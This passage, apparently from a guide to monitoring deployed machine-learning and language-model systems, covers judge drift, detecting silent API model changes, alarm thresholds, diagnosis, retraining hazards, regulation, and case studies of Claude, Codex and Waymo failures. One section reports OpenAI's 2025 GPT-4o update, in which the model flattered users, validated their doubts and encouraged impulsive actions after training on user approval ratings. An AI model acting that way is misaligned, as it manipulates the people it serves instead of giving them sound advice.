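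The judge's error rates may change when the lender replaces its assistant, because some models' mistakes are harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but uncorrected verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of calibration grades for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49.

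The cause was the divisor, s + c − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error elsewhere in the formula by 11. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide. A prediction-powered method got the direction right but overstated the gap at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's divisor with its uncertainty, and weakening the conclusion when the divisor is low or differs between models.

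The number of human grades needed depends on the LLM judge, the failure rate and the precision required. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a framework for calculating it, and advises against replacing people with LLM judges where grading requires value judgements, such as in safety or mental health. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

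### When the judge drifts

The judge is also a model, often one that another company runs and updates. To distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the assistant, Li proposes having the current judge repeatedly grade an anchor set of old cases that humans have already graded. The assistant can't affect these cases, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades changes, the judge has changed.

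Li tested this with 200 anchors, regrading one for every five live cases, and switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two judges' average scores differed by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors revealed the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 cases. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 cases, they revealed it in four of 60 runs on either dataset.

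A stricter judge is a harder problem because it lowers the assistant's scores, which can trigger an alarm about the assistant first. Li's rule waits up to 300 more cases for the anchors before attributing the drop to the assistant. It identified a change in the judge's instructions in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. In half of these runs the assistant had also got worse, but the rule reports only the judge in such cases, so the lender would have to recalibrate the judge and then check the assistant again.

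Because anchors are fixed, they also miss one kind of judge error. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people because the cases have changed. If the lender introduces a new type of loan, the judge may grade conversations about it badly while its grades on the old anchors stay the same, so detecting the error requires new human grades.

Netflix collected human grades while testing short explanations of why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, weighted toward newer titles. At least three people grade each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The system raises an alert if the LLM judge's score on any measure is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This threshold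 allows for weeks when the cases are hard for everyone, although a standard deviation based on about three raters is very uncertain.

The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so the trial did not test how well the alert works. People reading the samples still found problems that the agreement scores did not reflect, such as confusing explanations that met every requirement. The raters and the judge use the same guidelines, so they can agree perfectly on a case that the guidelines do not cover.

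### Detecting a silent model change

If the lender rents its language model from a provider, the provider might update the model, compress it to save money, or move it to different hardware without notice. The lender can test for such changes by sending the same prompts at different times and checking whether the answers still come from the same distribution. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by collecting large samples of text and applying a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

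Long answers are expensive to collect, so newer methods use less text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks only at the first token, the word or part of a word with which an answer begins. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities behind that token, which some providers return on request:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Do this ten times.
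2. Repeat the process later.
3. Average each token's values within each batch, and calculate the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the 20 records between the batches many times, as in the MMD test, to find out whether chance could explain the difference.

The shuffling is necessary because the probabilities vary slightly even when the model is the same, depending on the hardware and the other requests the server is processing. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models, some with only one step of extra training, and compared three methods. The costs are for hourly tests over a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

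| Method | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability tracking | One letter | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Output-distribution test | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.67 | $146 |

The first two AUCs are too close to separate with confidence, but the methods differ enormously in cost. The main limitation is that only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. Hourly tests also need a strict threshold, because at the 5 per cent level they would produce about 440 false alarms a year.

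Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services every hour for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per service per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. The test can't distinguish a new model from a new graphics chip, or an improvement from a fault. A lender that gets an alarm still has to run its own test prompts to find out whether the answers are worse.

A well-known dispute arose in 2023 over *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy when asked whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers took these results as proof that the model had become less capable.

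The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that could not recognise primes would score close to 100 per cent if it nearly always answered "prime" and close to zero if it nearly always answered "not prime". The June version had also begun to add formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running unedited, and Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code inside was correct. They later added composite numbers to the test, and the measured fall in accuracy was then from 84 to 51 per cent. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

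The study measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability, since the June version might have done as well with a different prompt. The change still broke the product for customers whose software ran the code GPT-4 generated without modifying it. Running a fixed set of test prompts every day would have caught it.

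## Diagnosing an alarm and choosing a response

An alarm means only that a statistic has crossed a threshold. Someone still has to find out whether the model has got worse and why, and then decide what to do.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the lender's salary model gets noticeably worse in two weeks of the year, and its monitor raises an alarm in 90 per cent of bad weeks and 10 per cent of normal ones. The monitor would then raise, on average, 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 real alarms and 50 × 0.1 = 5 false ones a year, so only about one alarm in four would be real. As with the model judge's flags, false alarms outnumber real ones because bad weeks are rare.

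| Bad weeks with an alarm | Normal weeks with an alarm | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.8 | 5 | 26% |
| 100% | 10% | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 42% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 78% |

Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of alarms that are real, while catching every bad week would barely change it. The lender can cut false alarms by waiting until two different signals agree. If both have the error rates in the first row and err independently, the lender gets 1.62 real alarms and 0.5 false ones a year, so 76 per cent are real. However, it misses 19 per cent of bad weeks instead of 10. Two signals calculated from the same records will often err together, so the gain is probably smaller.

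### Setting a threshold from costs

A monitor whose alarms are mostly false may still be worth having. Let F be the cost of investigating a false alarm, and M the loss that the lender suffers by missing a bad week, minus what the investigation would have cost. If p is the probability that the model has got worse, investigating is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

p > F / (F + M)

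If a false alarm costs 1,000 in staff time and a missed week costs 20,000, the lender should investigate whenever p, the probability that the alarm is real, exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. An alarm with a one-in-four chance of being real is well above that threshold.

Few lenders can calculate p directly, but they can compare thresholds by replaying them on past data. Suppose a loose threshold raises an alarm in 95 per cent of bad weeks and 30 per cent of normal ones, a middle one in 90 and 10 per cent, and a strict one in 60 and 1 per cent. With false alarms still costing 1,000 each, these are the yearly costs:

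| Cost of missing a bad week | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15,500 | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| 20,000 | 17,000 | 9,000 | 16,500 |
| 200,000 | 35,000 | 45,000 | 160,500 |

The strict threshold is cheapest when a missed week costs less than 7,500, and the loose one when it costs more than 100,000. The lender therefore needs only a rough figure for M, but it should be careful about whose losses it counts. If the model wrongly rejects 600 good applicants, most of the harm falls on them and does not appear in the lender's accounts.

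### Alert fatigue

These calculations assume that somebody investigates every alarm. Shreya Shankar and three colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) and found that frequent false alarms led engineers to stop taking alerts seriously. One engineer estimated that about 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action. Eighteen interviews can't establish how common this is, but it is plausible, because a lender with 20 monitors like the one above would get about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week.

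Fatigue can change which threshold is cheapest. In the last row of the table, the loose threshold costs the least, at 35,000 a year. But if engineers tire of its 17 or so alarms a year and investigate only half of them, they catch 0.95 bad weeks instead of 1.9, and the yearly cost rises to 217,500. The middle threshold would then be cheaper, at 45,000, if engineers still investigated all seven of its alarms.

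The lender can keep some of the loose threshold's sensitivity by using two levels. A large change pages the engineer on duty, while a small one goes into a queue that someone reads once a week. The lender can also record what each alarm led to, and remove or make less sensitive those that have never led to anything. Naveed and colleagues add that monitoring depends on clear responsibilities and escalation procedures as well as accurate detection. A page about blank incomes is nearly as useless as a false alarm if it goes to a data scientist who has no access to the income feed.

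### An order of diagnosis

Suppose the loan model's approval rate falls from 60 to 54 per cent in a week of 10,000 applications. Chance typically moves the rate by half a percentage point, so something has changed. It makes sense to start with causes that are quick to check and those that would invalidate later checks if missed.

**Logging.** Every later step uses the logs, so the engineer compares the number of logged applications with a separate count of forms submitted. If one server had stopped recording approvals, the approval rate would appear to fall while the model worked normally. Here both counts are 10,000.

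**Recent releases.** The approval rate fell from 60 per cent on Monday to 52.5 per cent on Tuesday and stayed there through Friday, so the engineer looks for anything that changed on Monday night. A release is quick to find in a dated record and usually quick to undo. The lender released nothing that night, but one of its credit bureaus switched to a new data format.

**The data pipeline.** The engineer compares the bureau's original records with the inputs the model received. The bureau now reports debts in cents, but the lender's software reads them as whole units, so a debt of 5,000 has become 500,000. Leest and colleagues describe how engineers trace such faults using lineage, a record of the sources and transformations behind each input. Lineage can identify the faulty table or pipeline run, but not how much the fault affects the model.

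**Slices.** A quarter of applicants have records from this bureau. The fault can't affect the half of them who have no debts, but the model now rejects nearly all the rest. The approval rate for the bureau's applicants is about 30 per cent, while everyone else's is still 60. The overall rate is then 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 60 = 52.5 per cent, so the fault accounts for the whole fall. The lender can also use the slice to list the 2,000 applications it needs to rescore, about 600 of which the model should have approved.

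**The population.** If the pipeline had been sound, the engineer would next have asked whether different people were applying. Suppose the model approves 70 per cent of applicants with long credit histories and 20 per cent of those with short ones. If the share of applicants with short histories rose from 20 to 32 per cent, the overall approval rate would fall from 60 to 54 per cent, even though the rate within each group stayed the same. The pipeline check has to come first because a fault can look exactly like a change in the population, as the music service's failed join did.

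The engineer checks for concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, last because all the other causes can look like it and because confirming it requires true outcomes. A fall in approvals is not evidence of concept drift, since a fixed model makes the same decisions when it receives the same inputs. The engineer would suspect concept drift if the error rate rose among applicants whose recorded inputs were correct and similar to those of past applicants.

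This order is a rule of thumb. An engineer who knows that a colleague replaced the model an hour before the alarm should check the new model first. Language-model systems may need an extra step. If the lender's assistant looks up documents before it replies, a poor answer could come from a missing document, an irrelevant one or a mistake in using the right one. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend assessing retrieval and generation separately.

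### Matching the response to the cause

If the possible harm is serious, the lender shouldn't wait for a diagnosis before acting. Leest and colleagues give the example of switching to a fallback and warning whoever uses the model's predictions. The lender could return to an older model or a simple set of rules, or hold all rejections until someone reviews them. Once it knows the cause, it can choose a lasting response.

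| Cause | Usual response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | Roll back to the previous version | The old version may not accept the current input format |
| Pipeline fault | Repair the feed and rescore affected cases | The lender has already acted on some decisions |
| Poor performance in one slice | Restrict use and pass those cases to people | Staff time |
| New mix of familiar applicants | Accept, or retrain with more weight on the growing groups | Few past cases may resemble the new ones |
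| Risk has risen evenly | Recalibrate | The rise may not be as even as it looks |
| Some applicants' risk has changed relative to others' | Retrain | Outcomes arrive late |

Recalibration keeps the model's ranking of applicants and corrects its probabilities. Suppose higher unemployment raises the default rate from 2 to 3 per cent among the safest borrowers and from 10 to 15 per cent among riskier ones. Multiplying every estimate by 1.5 corrects both, and the lender can estimate a single multiplier from far fewer outcomes than it would need to retrain a model with 50 inputs. If only people in the building trade default more often, a single multiplier would understate their risk and overstate everyone else's.

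Retraining suits that case better, but it is the slowest response. The lender won't have twelve-month outcomes from the new conditions for at least a year. Until then, it can watch for missed early payments, restrict the model's use, or apply what the Federal Reserve calls an overlay, an adjustment to the model's output. For example, the lender might add three percentage points to the estimated risk of applicants in the building trade. This relies on judgement, so the lender should later compare the adjusted estimates with those borrowers' outcomes.

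Restricting a model's use can create a lot of manual work. After the student campaign, half of the applicants have short credit histories, and the model misjudges 10 per cent of them. Passing them all to credit officers would reduce the model's error rate from 6 per cent overall to 2 per cent on the remaining cases. But reviewing 5,000 applications a week at 15 minutes each would take 1,250 hours, the work of more than thirty people. The lender might instead pass on only those near the cut-off.

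Sometimes the right response is to accept a change that doesn't affect the lender's decisions. The lender should record its reasons and a date to review them, because the change could become harmful if the lender later uses the model for something else.

### When software retrains the model automatically

Some organisations let software retrain and release a model on a schedule or after every alarm. This saves time when conditions change quickly and correct outcomes arrive soon. But with the salary model's monitor, retraining after every alarm would mean about seven new models a year, five of them after false alarms. Vaquet and Hinder found in simulations that even a correct alarm can lead to a worse model if the restart discards too much of what the old one had learned.

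Retraining on data recorded during a pipeline fault can also build the fault's errors into the model, even long after someone has repaired the fault. Suppose that for a few weeks the lender's software records some borrowers' debts as zero. In that time the lender approves 3,000 borrowers who really have no debts, 4 per cent of whom default, and 1,000 whose debts the software has wrongly recorded as zero, 16 per cent of whom default. The records then contain 4,000 apparently debt-free borrowers, of whom 280, or 7 per cent, defaulted.

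Because of the label delay, these loans enter the training data a year later. A model trained on them will overstate the risk of applicants with no debts, even though the live feed has been repaired. Testing the model on held-out loans from the same weeks won't reveal the problem, because the same fault affects those loans. The lender can prevent this by marking the affected records when it repairs the feed, so that the training software leaves them out or uses corrected debt figures.

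The second hazard is that the model's own decisions affect the data it learns from. Suppose two regions each send 5,000 applications a week, of which 2 per cent are forged. Investigators check 150 flagged applications in the first region and 50 in the second, and find that a fifth of those in each region are forged. If the training software counts unchecked applications as genuine, it records 30 forgeries in the first region and 10 in the second. Nothing in these records shows that the true rates are equal, so the retrained model treats forgery as three times as common in the first region and flags even more applications there.

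A successful intervention can cause the opposite error. Suppose the lender phones borrowers whom a model flags as likely to miss a payment. Without a call, 30 per cent of them would miss it, and after a call only 10 per cent do. A model retrained on these outcomes will rate such borrowers as fairly safe. The lender then stops calling them, and the rate of missed payments returns to 30 per cent. To avoid this, the lender has to record who got a call and keep a small random comparison group that gets none. Random checks of unflagged applications serve the same purpose for forgeries.

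A safer arrangement is to automate the training but have a person approve each release. Before approval, the lender can test the old and new versions on a fixed set of verified cases and on a recent random sample that clerks have checked, then look at the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong (negative flips). The old version stays ready in case the new one fails, a practice that the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues also described.

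### Duties to monitor and report

For an American bank, most of this is sound practice rather than a specific legal duty. Under guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April 2026, ongoing monitoring means evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the deviations are large or persistent, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

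The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from this guidance, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

The April guidance covers the lender's loan model but excludes generative AI and agents, such as the lender's assistant. In November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for examining these systems, using its new term for artificial intelligence, "super intelligence". The framework bases the level of control on the possible consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start transactions could therefore need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

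Law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that monitoring may address average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For the lender's assistant, that would mean looking for individual refunds sent to the wrong account as well as plotting the share of satisfied borrowers. The OCC's framework helps examiners decide what to ask, but sets no new requirements for banks.

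Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to monitor the system after release according to a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, which include deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Jones Walker puts the reporting deadlines at two to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. When accuracy falls, the provider has to find out whether anyone was harmed, because the fall alone is not a serious incident.

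The dates of these duties are less clear than they should be. In 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the requirements for them. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices

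The postponement doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, applies the two new dates to incident reporting too. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, says that both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of systems under Section A of Annex I. The central bank's reading seems to fit the text better, because Articles 72 and 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems and the classification rules do not yet apply. A maker of medical AI would still be wise to ask its national authority.

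The relevant date for the lender's loan model is therefore probably 2 December 2027. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, only three months earlier. The amendment removed the Commission's power to make a template compulsory. In 2025, the Commission published a draft form for reporting serious incidents for consultation.

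Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender could therefore bring an old model under the Act by redesigning it in response to an alarm, but probably not by repairing a data feed.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI in the United States. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, normally within 30 days of learning of them. These reports are a poor way to detect gradual degradation, because a hospital may not realise that the software caused a missed finding. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request imposed no new duties.

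The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A hospital-imaging company could use such a plan to retrain its model when performance falls, but only within the plan's limits and using its tests.

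## Failures that dashboards missed

Some failures never set off an alarm. In the cases below, the usual metrics showed little or no sign of trouble, and users or outsiders noticed most of the problems. The Codex case differs from the others because a long search found several small faults but no large one.

| System | What went wrong | What the usual metrics showed | Who noticed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
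| Claude, 2025 | Three server faults made some answers worse | No clear decline | Users | 8 to 30 days until the main fixes |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Three product changes made a coding agent worse | A slight loss or none | Users | 4 to 34 days until reversal |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | An update made the model flatter people | Good test results and user ratings | Expert testers before release, users after it | Two days after full release |
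| Codex, 2025 | Several small faults | Nothing unusual | Users | About six weeks of complaints |
| Epic's sepsis model | Poor warnings before treatment began | Good accuracy, according to the developer | University researchers | About three years after release |
| Health-cost algorithm | Black patients' needs underrated | Accurate cost predictions | University researchers | Findings in 2019, from patients of 2013 to 2015 |
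| Waymo's driverless cars | Cars passed stopped school buses | No collisions | Waymo's staff, a news report and bus cameras | About a week, but violations continued after the fix |

### Faults hidden in an average

Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of hardware. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

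- **Routing.** From 5 August, software sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour two days later.
- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English question might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle, or a program with obvious syntax errors.
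- **A compiler fault.** In late August, engineers removed a workaround from the previous December because they believed they had fixed its cause. This exposed a deeper fault in the code that picks the likeliest tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase to a routine change made that day.

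The routing fault shows how an average can dilute a serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that Sonnet 4 normally succeeds on 90 per cent of requests and that the wrong servers cut this to 60 per cent. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls only to 0.992 × 90 + 0.008 × 60 = 89.76 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the 5 per cent significance level, an engineer needs this many graded cases in each window:

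n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution's cut-offs for the significance level and the chance of detection.

| Cases compared | Success before | Success after | Graded cases needed per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% on the wrong servers | 90% | 89.76% | 248,000 |
| All requests, 16% on the wrong servers | 90% | 85.2% | 740 |
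| Only requests on the wrong servers | 90% | 60% | 29 |

The number of graded cases needed to detect a fault grows roughly with the inverse square of the share of requests it affects, so a fault that affects half as many requests takes about four times as many cases to detect.

An engineer who doesn't know which slice to examine can test them all, which still takes far fewer graded cases than watching the average. If 125 groups of servers each handle 0.8 per cent of requests, testing every group with a Bonferroni correction takes about 70 graded cases per group, or about 8,800 in all. That is about one twenty-eighth of the 248,000 needed when watching the average. This method works only if the logs record which server handled each request.

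Counting a symptom that is rare in normal operation also avoids dilution. Suppose one English reply in 100,000 normally contains stray Thai characters, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000. In 10,000 replies, the expected count rises from 0.1 to 10, and a few lines of code can count the affected replies without any grading. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such tests find only symptoms that somebody has thought of, so the company also plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

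An average over requests also hides how errors are distributed among users. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. If 1,000 users send 100 messages each and 800 messages are misrouted at random, most users have one misrouted message or none, but with sticky routing 16 users might have 50 each. A dashboard would show 0.8 per cent in both cases, so it should also plot the share of users with repeated failures.

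### Privacy limits on investigation

Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly ones users have not reported. Anthropic acknowledges that these limits kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

Reported conversations are easier to use, but there may be too few of them. Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations a week, with the success rates assumed above, and users report 1 per cent of failures. With 0.8 per cent of conversations on the wrong servers, there are about 1,024 failures and ten reports a week, and only about one report every three weeks comes from a conversation on the wrong servers. At 16 per cent, there are 1,480 failures and about 15 reports a week, six of them from conversations on the wrong servers. It is hard to distinguish a rate of ten reports a week from a rate of 15 using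 a single week's data.

The lender would have the same difficulty with its assistant, whose conversations contain details of people's debts. It can still compare error rates by server without reading any text, run code that returns only counts, and send test questions about invented accounts. Summaries by topic would help less, because a routing fault affects every topic. Somebody usually has to read a conversation to see what went wrong, so the lender should decide beforehand who may read them, who must give permission, and how long to keep the text.

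### Complaints without one large fault

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The complaints had grown around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although staff saw no immediate evidence of a decline, either in the main product metrics or when they used Codex themselves. The Codex team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All employees switched to the setup that customers used, and a small group spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one.

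The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. It did find smaller problems:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the team removed it.
- A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens made it switch languages in mid-answer, in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.
- When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted and recreated it, which could cause trouble if something interrupted the work.
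- Results got worse each time the software replaced a long conversation with a summary to free up space, and a growing share of sessions used this feature.

Growing use of summaries can lower average quality even if the model doesn't change, just as a new mix of applicants can raise the lender's error rate.

Users also complained that tasks took longer, while the charts showed faster response times. Both could be true, because in a few reported sessions the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits, which would barely show in a chart of response times across the whole service.

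OpenAI was investigating its own product, and several small faults can together cause considerable trouble for users who encounter them. Still, the case is a reason not to treat complaints as proof of a large failure. Complaints may also rise because people attempt harder work or read about other people's complaints. Tibo reports that customers were connecting more tools to Codex over time, and the team's evaluations favoured simpler setups.

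### Behaviour that the tests did not cover

A fault can also go undetected because no test creates the conditions in which it appears. After a month of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic traced them to three product changes, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In force | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster replies | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits |
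| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The fault appeared only after an hour's inactivity |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | The chosen evaluations showed no loss |

Anthropic reduced the reasoning deliberately, as a trade-off. It had measured the loss but misjudged how much it mattered to users, most of whom kept the default setting.

When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the agent's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn as well, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its previous choices. Users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The change that introduced the bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce,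 and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

A test could detect such a bug by simulating an hour's pause, but not if it always opens a new session. The operating data may also have contained a clue, since the bug stopped the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. A chart of how often resumed sessions reused stored input might have revealed the problem before any measure of answer quality did.

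Anthropic later had two of its models review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. Automated review might therefore catch such a bug today, but only if the reviewing model has the code that shows how the separate parts of the system interact.

The instruction to shorten replies had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both models. By the formula above, detecting a fall in success from 80 to 77 per cent takes about 2,900 tasks per version, and a test with 500 would detect it only about one time in five. Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the number needed.

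In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, without a release test for sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch the update.

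OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The good user ratings were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model during training, and it believes the combined changes weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating. If training teaches a model to win approval, a high approval rate afterwards partly measures how well that training worked, which makes it a less reliable measure of whether the advice is good.

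OpenAI now says it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. Giving every tester a veto could also block harmless updates, and OpenAI does not report how often testers disliked an update that turned out to be harmless. An easier first step is to measure whether the testers' impression is right. They could have written 200 messages in which someone proposes a bad plan, then counted how many plans each version endorsed. If the old version endorsed 20 and the new one 60, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance.

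### School buses and Waymo

Waymo's monitor detected the first known case of a fault in its driverless taxis, but the company had difficulty establishing how common the fault was and whether the repair had worked. Waymo gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator.

In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After a car stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, the software could wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on. Waymo's field monitoring found such an event on 22 September. In October, its engineers identified the cause while investigating a rise in similar events, and between 5 and 17 November the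 company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. No car had hit anyone as a result of the fault, so a count of collisions would not have revealed it.

Outsiders were collecting their own evidence. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). That incident, in Atlanta, also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024.

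Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have had the update, because the rollout took until 17 November.

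That explanation can't account for later incidents. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the December recall. One on 12 January had a different immediate cause. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Monitoring only the driving software would have missed the assistant's role.

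In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo declared the fix complete. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations cover only the violations that somebody recorded and pursued.

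The choice of denominator also matters here. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in 2025, so the Austin district's average of 1.5 violations a week is less than one per million miles driven by the whole fleet. But a car can break this rule only when it meets a stopped school bus. If Waymo's cars met 300 stopped school buses a week in Austin, the violation rate would be one in every 200 encounters. The regulator therefore asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has said that its November update made its cars better than human drivers at obeying the rule, and five other vehicles did pass the same bus on 12 January. Testing that claim requires the violation rates per encounter for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, on similar roads and at similar times of day.

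### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

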